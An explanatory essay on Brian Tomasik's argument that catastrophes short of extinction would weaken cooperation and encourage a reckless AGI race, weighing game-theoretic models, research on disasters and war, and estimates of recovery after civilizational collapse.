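# Brian Tomasik on how catastrophes short of extinction would affect future compromise

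## The question Tomasik asks and what he means by compromise

Brian Tomasik is an American researcher and essayist who writes about how to reduce suffering, including in the distant future. In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he asks how a pandemic, nuclear war or financial collapse that humanity survived would affect later cooperation. He is mainly concerned with cooperation on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what human minds can do. His answer, which he called unsettled, was that such disasters would probably make war and a reckless race to build AGI more likely, and so lead to more suffering in the long run.

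Tomasik studied computer science at Swarthmore College and from 2009 worked at Microsoft on ranking search results for Bing. He had published essays on utilitarian ethics online since 2006, at first under the pseudonym Alan Dawrst. He was still at Microsoft when he first wrote the catastrophe essay, on 24 February 2013. In July of that year he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on reducing suffering in the long-run future, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. The institute, which now hosts the essay, became the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020. It explained that its old name had seemed confusing and grandiose for a small research group (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). Tomasik remains an adviser, according to the center's *Team* page.

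Tomasik made major changes to the essay in November 2013 and last updated it on 4 December 2017. In July 2015, he added a note withdrawing his support for work on extinction risks other than AI, but he left the older argument in place below it.

### A question about survivors

Tomasik writes about non-extinction catastrophes, disasters that kill very many people or break down societies but leave survivors who can go on or rebuild. Most discussion of global catastrophes instead concerns the immediate harm or the small chance that nobody survives. He thinks AGI is the only known technology highly likely to kill everyone. The Global Catastrophic Risks Survey of 2008, which he cites, gives some support for treating the other dangers as mainly survivable. Its median estimates were 10% for nuclear war killing more than a billion people and 1% for nuclear war causing extinction. For the biggest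 engineered pandemic, the two figures were 10% and 2%.

If numbers like these are right, most very large disasters would leave survivors who go on to make political and technical choices. Tomasik picks out three features of their society that could matter for the long run: how far nations cooperate, how humane people's moral views are, and how fiercely groups compete to develop technology first. He treats cooperation as one of the most important factors overall.

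Setting extinction aside makes the question manageable, but a finding that holds only if humanity survives cannot settle whether to prevent a disaster that might kill everyone. Settling that requires taking the possibility of extinction into account, as Tomasik did in 2015.

### Why a suffering reducer cares who controls AGI

The question makes sense in light of Tomasik's negative utilitarianism. Utilitarians judge acts by their effect on total welfare. Negative utilitarians hold that the overriding aim is to reduce suffering, and that creating new happiness does not make up for it. Tomasik gives overriding priority to suffering so severe that the sufferer would refuse to endure it for any amount of later happiness. Someone who values humanity's future for its own sake can oppose a nuclear war on that ground alone, but a negative utilitarian also has to consider what people would go on to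 do with or without the war.

Tomasik worries most that they would spread into space. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) put the chance that space colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%, not counting happiness. For most ways in which colonization could reduce suffering, he finds a counterpart that would increase it at least as much. Colonizers might rescue suffering animals on other planets, for instance, but nobody has found any such animals, and colonizers could also seed lifeless planets with wildlife that suffers as Earth's does. They could also use the energy of stars to run vast numbers of simulated minds, some of which might feel pain. The 70% is his overall judgment after weighing these possibilities.

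Such dangers are now usually called s-risks, short for suffering risks. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out the concept in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), three years after Tomasik's essay. An older definition, repeated in the *S-risk FAQ*, requires suffering that vastly exceeds all that has existed on Earth so far. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni writes of "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering and distinguishes incidental s-risks, which are side effects of some large project, from agential ones, in which someone intends the harm, and natural ones. Tomasik's fear about an AGI race is mostly of the incidental kind, because competitors could cause suffering without wanting to if they are in too much of a hurry to avoid it.

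Tomasik repeatedly discusses a form of incidental suffering that involves subroutines, the parts of a computer program that each do one particular job. In *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, on Essays on Reducing Suffering, he uses "suffering subroutines" to mean small agent-like parts of a larger system that one might regard as suffering to some degree. *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) gives the example of an advanced AI that wants to improve its physics, so it sets up many research teams inside itself to work on string theory and compete for computing power. The AI could motivate the teams with a little pleasure at each discovery, or with constant discomfort that lifts for a while whenever they find something. If both designs work about equally well, the choice depends on whether anyone with power over the AI cares. A faction that wanted to fill the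 galaxy with art or adventure might lose very little by agreeing to the kinder design. Tomasik hopes compromise will bring about concessions like this, in which one side gives up little for something the other values highly.

Tomasik is far from sure how much very simple subroutines matter. He notes that even a blissful civilization would contain them, and that anyone who cares a lot about them might do better to focus on the total amount of computation than on how humane the civilization is. This is in tension with the catastrophe essay because, if he is right, a kind and cooperative civilization that grew enormous could contain more suffering than a brutal one that stayed small.

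Tomasik thinks suffering reducers have only a very small chance of stopping colonization, because someone will go on developing the technology, and the people who do will end up with most of the world's power. He would rather suffering reducers bargain with those people, letting them expand in return for safeguards against suffering.

### What a deal is worth

Compromise here means that groups with different values share control of the future instead of fighting for all of it. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) illustrates its appeal with two imaginary factions: deep ecologists, who want to preserve natural ecosystems as they are, pain included, and animal welfarists, who want to drastically reduce suffering in the wild, even if that means eliminating most wildlife habitat. They are racing to control the first AGI, and the winner can impose its values on everything within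 reach of Earth. Tomasik scores total victory at 100 and total defeat at 0. The sides are equally strong, so each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected score of 0.5 × 100 = 50 from fighting.

A deal can give each side more than 50 because each cares about some parts of what it wants more than others. The ecologists may care more about the diversity of species and about big, majestic animals than about the number of termites, and some might settle for lifelike robots. The welfarists can therefore offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of everything. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as total victory, so each side would get 60 for certain.

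In an appendix he gives a formula for the best deals available,

y = 100 − x²/100,

where x is the welfarists' score and y the ecologists'. The curve bulges outwards, which is another way of putting the point about termites. If the ecologists step down from total victory by a single point, to 99, the welfarists rise from 0 to 10. Setting x equal to y gives the equal split: x² + 100x − 10,000 = 0, so x is about 61.8. Had the line of possible deals been straight, the equal split would have been worth 50 to each side and neither would have had a reason to prefer it to a fight.

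Risk aversion strengthens the case for compromise. Tomasik imagines an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and little else. She needs only a small share of the cosmos, so she values a guaranteed small share far more than a tiny chance of getting all of it.

These bargains are unfair because no faction will accept less than it could expect from fighting, so the odds of victory set the starting point. In Tomasik's example, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%. He applies the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The ecologists get about 88 points and the welfarists about 34, which is 8 and 14 more than they could expect from a fight, but the weaker side remains far behind. Tomasik describes this as "might makes right" and sees no way around it. Wild animals have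 no bargaining power, so they get only what some powerful faction wants on their behalf. Suffering reducers are a small group, so on this model they should expect a modest share, though a more certain one than they could win by force.

Some agents would still rather gamble. If someone believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, and M is all the matter within reach, then a guaranteed half of the matter is worth (M/2)², or M²/4, while a 50% chance of all of it is worth M²/2 on average, which is twice as much. Tomasik thinks that agents with such increasing returns are rare, but he advises caution in case they exist. Two factions also have nothing to gain from a deal if they are indifferent to risk and want wholly incompatible things, such as paperclips and staples, because each values a guaranteed share as much as an equal chance of everything. Offering people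 money for something they hold sacred also tends to make them less willing to compromise.

The parties also often miss a deal that would benefit them. They may disagree about who would win, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Someone also has to enforce the terms. Peaceful societies have contracts and courts for this, but Tomasik expects enforcement to be much harder in the development of AI, especially once one faction has no opposition left. A catastrophe could destroy the trust and institutions that factions need to reach a deal, and this is probably how it would do its damage. It need not change what the factions want, or therefore which deals would benefit them.

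### How much a lost deal could cost

To illustrate such damage in Tomasik's model with figures that are not his, suppose that two equally strong factions have a 60% chance of agreeing on the equal split, and that otherwise they fight. Each can expect 0.6 × 61.8 + 0.4 × 50, or about 57.1. If a disaster cuts the chance of a deal to 40%, each can expect 0.4 × 61.8 + 0.6 × 50, or about 54.7, which is roughly 4% less. Even a disaster that turned a certain deal into a certain fight would lower each side's expected value only from 61.8 to 50.

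Tomasik's own guess about the stakes goes far beyond this. He writes in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that a future with an AGI race could be worse in expectation than a slow and cautious one by "maybe 10%, 50%, 100%, or even 1000%". He doesn't explain how he arrived at these percentages or say what they measure. The natural reading is expected suffering, in which case 1000% worse means eleven times as much. He adds, also without a calculation, that things could get worse by more than they could get better.

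The toy model cannot produce numbers like these because fighting does not reduce the value of winning in it. Tomasik objects to a race because factions in a hurry would build whatever AGI they can get to work, and it may serve nobody's values well. If haste halved the value of winning, a fight would be worth 25 to each side, and the same drop in the chance of a deal would lower each side's expected value from about 47.1 to 39.7, three times the earlier loss. The model's scale also stops at 0, so it leaves out outcomes much worse than defeat, the ones a negative utilitarian fears most. His argument therefore depends much more on how badly a race would distort AGI than on the gains from trade that the factions would forgo, and he has only a guess, spanning a factor of a hundred, about the size of that distortion.

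For a negative utilitarian to oppose non-extinction catastrophes on Tomasik's grounds, all of the following would have to hold:

- Catastrophes make war and hostility between the survivors more likely.
- War and hostility make a reckless AGI race more likely and compromise less so.
- If society collapses altogether, the people who rebuild it are on average no more cooperative or humane than people today.
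- An AGI that emerges from a race causes more suffering than one that cautious, cooperating groups build, and space colonization multiplies the difference.
- The suffering avoided in this way outweighs the suffering that comes from making human survival, and with it colonization, more likely.

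## How a disaster could raise or lower cooperation over AI

Tomasik argues that the dislocation from a disaster could lead to war, and that war could lead to a reckless AGI race. These first two steps in his argument are easiest to test for disasters that leave governments, armies and laboratories working.

### From disaster to arms race

Most of his evidence comes from the history of nuclear weapons. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he observes that states have always developed them because of international conflict. During World War II, the United States employed more than 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project, which cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars, and Nazi Germany had its own project, which it never completed. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China developed theirs during the Cold War. India built its bomb because of its conflict with China, Pakistan because of the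 harsh terms that ended its 1971 war with India, and Israel because of conflicts with its neighbors. Tomasik concludes that war tends to bring heavy public investment in technology, a willingness to take risks to be first, and hostility that makes cooperation difficult.

Tomasik's examples make a link between conflict and weapons programs believable, but he lists only states that wanted nuclear weapons. Many wars have ended without either side starting a nuclear program, so the list cannot show how much a war raises the odds of one. These conflicts also did not grow out of a pandemic or a financial collapse, and his argument most needs evidence that such disasters lead to conflict.

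In a companion piece, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Tomasik worries about hostility between states as well as haste in developing AI, because hostile states are more willing to use AI as a weapon and less willing to give foreigners' values weight in its design. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, had raised the further concern that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replies that they would also not share what they learned about making it more capable, which would slow everyone down, so he finds the net effect of secrecy unclear.

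The Global Catastrophic Risks Survey, his source for the low odds of extinction, also suggests that large disasters are fairly likely. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, conducted it informally in July 2008 among people attending a conference on such risks, who gave their best guesses for the period up to 2100. Tomasik reports these medians among others:

| Disaster | More than 1 million dead | More than 1 billion dead | Extinction |
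|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts debated their estimates with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The median estimate of the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 8% among nuclear experts and 4% among superforecasters. For extinction through nuclear war, the medians were 0.55% and 0.074%. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the experts' 8% is close to the 2008 figure for a billion deaths. Both groups thought extinction less likely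 than the conference participants had. These estimates support Tomasik's assumption that nuclear wars would nearly always leave survivors, but they don't cover how the survivors would behave.

Tomasik suspects that people would be less compassionate after a catastrophe. He argues that frightened or impoverished people have less energy to care about the suffering of others, and that powerless computer programs in some future civilization would be their lowest priority. He cites no research for this, and his own experience suggests the opposite, since many of the people he knows who care most about suffering have lived through severe trauma or depression.

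### Whether disasters start wars

Researchers have mostly studied disasters such as floods, droughts and storms, with mixed results. In *Contention, cooperation, and context*, Canavan and Ide reviewed the peer-reviewed studies published from 2000 to 2022. In 55% of them, researchers concluded that disasters raise the risk of political conflict, and in 23% that disasters lower it. The evidence for an increase was strongest for low-intensity conflict. These percentages do not measure the size of the effects.

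Broad comparisons of countries give Tomasik less support. *Does disaster contribute to armed conflict?*, which covers 163 countries between 1990 and 2017, found that disasters and armed conflicts coincided far more often over time, but that disasters had no statistically significant direct relation to conflict. This may be because only some countries are vulnerable. *Multi-method evidence for when and how climate-related disasters contribute to armed conflict* (2020) found that disasters raise the risk only in settings with large populations, political exclusion of ethnic groups and low development, mainly by giving armed groups an opportunity.

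*Rise or Recede?* compared 21 armed conflicts that were already under way when a major climate-related disaster struck. Six escalated afterwards, seven de-escalated and eight did not change. Conflicts tended to escalate when the disaster shifted the balance of power and one side, usually the rebels, increased its military effort. Fighting declined when the disaster weakened one side and the other could not take advantage.

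Tomasik's causal chain requires hostility between states that could build AGI, and the evidence for that step is even thinner. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Natural Disasters and Political Violence* (2019) excludes wars between states from its review on the grounds that disasters are unlikely to cause them. Established rivals may be an exception. Between 1900 and 2010, pairs of states hit by sudden disasters went less time between militarized disputes, especially when they were rivals with serious domestic unrest and other rivals. A militarized dispute can stop far short of war but might still end talks on AI.

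These results come from disasters much smaller than the ones in the 2008 survey, and nobody knows whether they would hold for a pandemic that killed a billion people. For pandemics and financial collapses, the first step in the argument is a reasonable worry with modest support. Nuclear war doesn't depend on that step, because it is already a war between states that have advanced technology or are allied to states that do.

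### Whom war makes people cooperate with

Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* that people who have lived through wartime violence tend to behave more cooperatively afterwards, which seems to contradict Tomasik. They reanalyzed data from 16 studies, most of which compared people who had suffered more violence with otherwise similar people who had suffered less. Exposure to violence raised people's scores on an index of cooperative behavior by 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, a small but statistically clear increase.

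In an experiment in Sierra Leone, eight years after exposure to the civil war's violence, participants divided rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. Victims of violence were 23 percentage points less selfish than other people when the partner came from their own village, with no comparable difference when the partner came from a distant one. Across the experimental games that Bauer and colleagues could pool, exposure to violence raised generosity and cooperation towards members of the participant's own group by about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to roughly the 60th percentile. The effect towards outsiders was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, though it rests on only four estimates. In Tajikistan, where neighbors had fought neighbors, people exposed to violence trusted an anonymous fellow villager less, especially in places where the opposing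 groups lived side by side.

*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló 2025), a much larger analysis, casts doubt on most of the earlier encouraging findings. It reanalyzed the original data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries and found that violence had no effect on voting or general trust. The apparent gain in altruism disappeared in quasi-experimental studies, where something close to chance determined who suffered. People exposed to violence joined more social groups, with a standardized effect of 0.07, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after Barceló corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

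The findings on hostility held up better. Exposure to violence increased antagonism towards wartime enemies by 0.07 and the sense of threat from them by 0.08, and both effects were at least as large in the quasi-experimental studies. Voting for parties aligned with one's own wartime group rose by 0.12. These effects are small too, but Barceló found little sign that they fade. Half of the studies measured attitudes between 4 and 22 years after the violence.

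This supports a narrower version of Tomasik's argument. Violence seems to turn people against the enemy they fought without making them harsher in general. Barceló found no systematic shift towards authoritarian views, hawkish security policies or intolerance of uninvolved minorities. A war between the United States and China would leave them hostile to each other, and hostility between those two countries could do the most damage to a bargain over AGI. A civil war in a country with no AI industry might barely affect the prospects for such a bargain.

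Both analyses compare people within societies, so neither can show what war does to a whole country or its foreign policy. Governments sometimes overcome popular resentment. West Germany joined NATO, the alliance led by its former enemies, ten years after World War II ended, although fear of the Soviet Union was a major reason.

### Common enemies, inoculation and time to think

Tomasik thinks a shared danger could also bring rivals together. He cites the Robbers Cave study of 1954, in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team took 22 boys to a summer camp in Oklahoma, divided them into two groups and had them compete. The boys became hostile, then grew friendlier when they had to solve problems together, such as restoring the camp's water supply. Tomasik wonders whether climate change could similarly unite nations and give them practice for the harder job of cooperating on AGI.

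Sherif's study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The psychologist Gina Perry (2018) described in *The Lost Boys* how the researchers had stoked the boys' hostility, and how Sherif abandoned an earlier attempt in 1953 after the boys refused to turn on each other. The analogy is also flawed because the boys could blame the broken water supply on somebody outside both groups, whereas after a nuclear exchange or an engineered pandemic each side might well blame the other. A natural disaster is a better match, and Canavan and Ide found support for "disaster diplomacy", cooperation between opponents after a disaster, as one reason conflict sometimes declines.

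Tomasik uses the term "inoculation" for cases where a limited harm prompts people to build institutions that prevent a greater one later. For example, governments founded the United Nations after World War II in the hope of avoiding another such war. He contrasts this with a "slippery slope", where a harm leads to more of the same. He argues that World War II would not have happened without World War I, and that each round of retaliation convinces both sides that the other started it. He thinks slippery slopes are more common than inoculation outside immune systems.

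Tomasik supports this with a few well-known examples, and one could pick others. Even two of his own are hard to reconcile, since the victors of World War I also founded the League of Nations to keep the peace, and it failed to prevent the second war. Barceló's results are better evidence for Tomasik's view, because they show that hostility outlasts the violence, while most of the gains in cooperation disappear under scrutiny. But those results only cover wars, so an earthquake or a pandemic might still do some good.

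A disaster might also slow the economy and with it the development of AI, giving humanity more time to think. Tomasik doesn't know whether this would help. Richer and faster-moving societies can afford to have more people study the dangers, can monitor new technology better, and tend to have less social animosity.

This possible benefit is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, in which disasters speed up AGI. The outcome probably depends on what the disaster destroys. Advanced AI needs data centers and chip factories, and a war that wrecked them would delay AGI regardless of what the survivors wanted. A crisis that frightened governments but left the factories intact would be much more likely to produce the race Tomasik fears.

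### Who would be racing

Tomasik expected the AI race to be between states. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* he predicted that the American military would eventually confiscate an advanced AI project from Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead of them. He allowed that this might not happen if AI advanced too suddenly for anyone to react, or if its developers stayed hidden or moved to a country that protected them. He also quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thought that governments would probably put more resources into AI than any company once they took it seriously.

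So far they have not. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and private funding has reached a scale that Tomasik did not foresee. Anthropic alone has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That is more than twenty times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project.

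States are nevertheless fighting over control. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Members of Congress have also put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, but none is law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Tomasik allowed that governments might only partner closely with companies, and his prediction may yet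 come true in that form.

The change matters because companies can race even without a war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage warns that AI companies are already cutting corners on safety under competitive pressure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, found less of a race between states. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers were letting anyone download many advanced models.

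A catastrophe now would therefore interrupt a commercial race, and the slow, cautious future with which Tomasik compared it may not be possible even without a catastrophe. If war led governments to take over AI development, it would add hostility and secrecy but might also reduce the number of competitors. Tomasik conceded in the Center on Long-Term Risk companion piece that a race between governments "could easily be preferable" to one among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate. Governments could at least impose a moratorium on private work. A catastrophe could thus harm the prospects for cooperation much less than he supposed, and some catastrophes might even improve them.

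### Whether states would choose to race

Tomasik assumed that whoever builds AGI first can take over the world. If so, each state seems to have a reason to race regardless of what the others do. The philosopher David Chalmers heard this reasoning at the West Point military academy, where cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not prevent the creation of advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

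Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the same assumption makes it foolish to race to build artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task. If it gave its owner a decisive military advantage, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Tight security would make an attack more tempting, while lax security would let rivals steal the technology and catch up. The winner might lose control of a system stronger than any army, and any few people who did control it would have dangerous power over their own country. On this account, a race can cause a catastrophe as well as result from one.

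They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustrative table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With numbers like these, states could cooperate despite a great deal of mistrust.

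Cooperation becomes fragile when the value of mutual restraint falls. If that value is 3 instead of 10, a state needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same, so a war that cut its confidence from 60% to 40% would lead it to race. This is the most plausible way for Tomasik's mechanism to work, because it only requires each side to trust the other less, not to become more aggressive or change its view of AI.

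Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject racing, but their payoffs make cooperation more vulnerable to mistrust. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice. They then lower the value of a mutual race because it risks catastrophe, and the value of racing alone because the leader may not gain a decisive advantage. In the resulting game, mutual restraint and racing alone are both worth 3, a mutual race is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back still does better by racing, because it loses nothing if the rival holds back and gains a point if the rival races.

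Their case therefore depends on a state's ability to influence its rival. They argue that racing convinces other countries that they must race too, and that a country that holds back can use deterrence and offers of cooperation to keep others from starting. They add that the risk of human extinction may make racing worse than the table implies. A war would weaken the central part of this argument, because recent enemies would find it harder to reassure each other.

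James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, the advantage that would justify a race does not exist. Karl Mueller, also writing there, points out that a leader who wrongly fears that a rival is about to gain such an advantage may still attack. Barceló's evidence suggests that war makes people more inclined to see their former enemies as a threat, but whether it has the same effect on heads of government is unknown.

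Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster, more transparent AI race could be safer than a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. War might speed up the race, but it would be unlikely to make it more transparent.

Inspections could in principle replace trust. Katzke and Futerman think they would work, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon, disagree because they think military and civilian AI are so entangled that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. Few governments would give such access to a state they had recently fought.

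## Whether a society rebuilt after collapse would be better or worse

After a catastrophe that ended industrial civilization, nobody would build AGI until the survivors' descendants had recovered advanced technology. How much suffering they caused would depend on whether they recovered it and, if so, on what they valued and how they governed themselves.

### Whether the survivors would recover

Tomasik thinks civilization in general is fairly robust. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he points out that people built civilizations independently in Egypt, the Fertile Crescent, China and the Americas, and that new empires often replaced those that collapsed in Egypt and China. He is less sure about industry, which may have arisen only once. Trade already connected much of the world by then, so no region could have industrialized in isolation. But he believes China and Europe were both close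 to industrializing in the early 1800s, and he notes that they invented printing independently.

Tomasik finds it implausible that survivors would never relearn how industry works, because they would have written records. They might still lack the resources or social organization to rebuild it, since developing countries industrialize slowly even with peace and trade. He expects war to force survivors to improve their technology eventually, so he considers the return of technology more certain than the return of democracy.

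Two researchers he cites are also fairly optimistic. Carl Shulman guessed that even if nuclear war killed the overwhelming majority of people, the risk of never recovering would be "on the lower end". Stuart Armstrong argued that people have formed governments throughout history, that lasting chaos is rare, and that many technically skilled people would survive, for example in submarines.

The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, started from a much smaller group. He assumed that 100 people living close together could keep humanity going, because groups of about 70 seem to have colonized Polynesia and the New World. They would live as hunter-gatherers until they could support farming, then double in number about every thousand years, as early farmers did. Hanson expected humanity to regain its present population and productivity within twenty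 thousand years of starting to farm. That allows twenty doublings, enough to turn 10,000 farmers into about 10 billion people. His estimate leaves out the time before farming, which could be long, since by his figures early hunter-gatherers took a quarter of a million years to double in number.

Earlier generations would also have used up the most accessible fuels and minerals. Hanson thinks this would matter little because growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources. Tomasik leans the same way but cautions that growth may require some minimum amount of resources, since no economy can grow with none at all.

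Luisa Rodriguez examined the problem one material at a time, drawing on Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization from scratch. A single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what Great Britain produced in 1850, and survivors could reach surface coal without advanced technology. They could also make charcoal from wood and melt down scrap metal from abandoned cities. Easily mined sulfur is mostly gone, but they could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral. Rodriguez concluded that there is enough material for one recovery and perhaps a few, but not clearly enough for many.

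She then estimated how long recovery would take if survivors fell back to hunting and gathering. Her starting point was 10,000 years, roughly the time between the first farms and the first factories. She adjusted this for the advantages and handicaps that survivors would inherit, each expressed as a multiple of the original speed:

| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 | 1.5 |
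| Knowledge from books and relics | 1.1 | 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 | 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 | 10 |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9 | 1 |
| All factors multiplied | 2.7 | 90 |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain's industrial revolution was a lucky accident, she starts from 90,000 years instead, and the range becomes 1,000 to 33,000 years.

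The survival of institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for the scientific method, is by far the largest factor in Rodriguez's estimate of recovery time, and she calls her view of it very speculative. Without that factor, the others multiply to between about 0.5 and 9, and her best guess lengthens to between 1,100 and 18,000 years. Her estimate of a quick recovery therefore largely assumes that good institutions would outlast the collapse, which Tomasik doubts.

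Rodriguez estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery, but her calculation includes only the risk that a natural disaster kills everyone before civilization recovers. It leaves out the chance that survivors never industrialize or that they destroy themselves first. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and later posted it with a warning that parts were probably wrong. She now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did then, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for a very long time.

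Historians disagree about how much luck the first industrial revolution required. Nick Beckstead interviewed several of them for GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). David Christian argued that a species able to pass large amounts of knowledge between generations was bound to discover how to use fossil fuels. Joel Mokyr thought that nobody would have invented computers or nuclear reactors without Europe's unusual scientific culture of experimenting and questioning authority. Beckstead himself guessed that recovery is significantly more likely than not.

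Even the population might not recover by itself. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden 2023) compares three economic models of how many children people have. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors of a disaster have more resources each, and the population grows back. In the second model, parents weigh the cost of children against their income. A disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion leaves wages unchanged, so parents have no economic reason to have more children, and the population stays smaller permanently. Recovery is also unlikely in the third model, where social norms determine family size.

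This is a greater worry for disasters that leave modern life intact than for a full collapse. As *Population After a Catastrophe* points out, fertility was high throughout recorded history until France's began to fall in the 1700s, and it has since dropped as living conditions improved. Descendants of a collapsed society would be poor farmers for a long time and would probably have large families.

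Rodriguez's concern about repeated collapse also appears in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, in which Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten possible futures over a thousand years. In one, a society starts with 600 units of resources, uses 2.5 a year and collapses after 240 years. It lies dormant for a century, then restarts with only 60 units, which last 24 years. If it keeps collapsing and restarting this way, it is active for about 38% of the millennium, which matches the lowest figure they report. They chose such values by reasoning about imagined societies, not from observation, and assumed that every collapse ends in at least partial recovery. Their results show how scarce resources could trap a society in repeated collapses, but can't be used to estimate its chance of escaping.

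### Whether a reset would make things worse

Tomasik's first argument against a reset is that the present is humane by historical standards. He relies on the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which describes six trends towards peace and cooperation. Cities and governments reduced violence between groups, and larger kingdoms absorbed small warring territories. Slavery, torture and corporal punishment declined. The great powers have not fought one another directly since World War II, and other conflicts have become less common since the Cold War. People have also extended more moral concern to women, minorities, gay people and animals.

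Tomasik calls a collapse a "roll of the dice" on the conditions from which society would develop again, and he thinks those conditions have more room to get worse than to get better. He cites Sparta, totalitarian states and the mafia as evidence that ruthless organizations can be effective. A technologically advanced dictatorship would have less need to accommodate its people's values, so it would compromise less in how it used AGI.

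Pinker's trend towards peace is less secure than it looks. Hanson wrote before Pinker's book appeared, but the statistics he collected on disasters raise a problem for it. They suggest that the chance of a war killing more than *s* people follows a power law,

P(S > s) = ks^(−α),

where *k* is a constant and α is about 0.41. Making a war ten times deadlier multiplies its probability by only 10^(−0.41), or about 0.39. If the law held at every scale, then among wars that killed at least a million people, 39% would kill at least ten million and 15% at least a hundred million. Most expected deaths would come from rare, enormous wars, so several decades without one could be luck. Hanson notes that researchers dispute how widely such laws apply. The objection also leaves the decline of slavery and torture untouched.

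For a suffering reducer, the treatment of animals is a more serious objection. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) that factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 it killed more than 70 billion land animals a year. They also warn that people will see history as progress if they judge it by the values that history gave them. They add that much past progress came from mistreated groups that protested and went on strike. Chickens cannot do this, and future engineers could design digital minds never to complain. Pinker's trends therefore offer little reassurance about the suffering subroutines that worry Tomasik.

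Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) surveys the rise and fall of hundreds of societies over 5,000 years. In a passage quoted in a hostile review by the New Zealand site Scoop, Kemp writes that past collapses were regional and often benefited most people, but that a collapse today would be global. According to *The People's History of Collapse*, he also argues that inequality makes societies fragile and democratic participation makes them resilient. Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026) reports that he acknowledges 99.99% of the people who lived in those millennia are missing from the historical record.

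The Black Death, which killed between 30% and 60% of Europeans, shows how survivors can gain. Labor became scarce, wages rose and serfdom weakened in Western Europe. Rodriguez cites the economic historian Gregory Clark, who found that the gains had faded within a century. Beckstead adds that the plague struck before modern scientific and social progress began, so it cannot show whether such progress would survive a similar shock.

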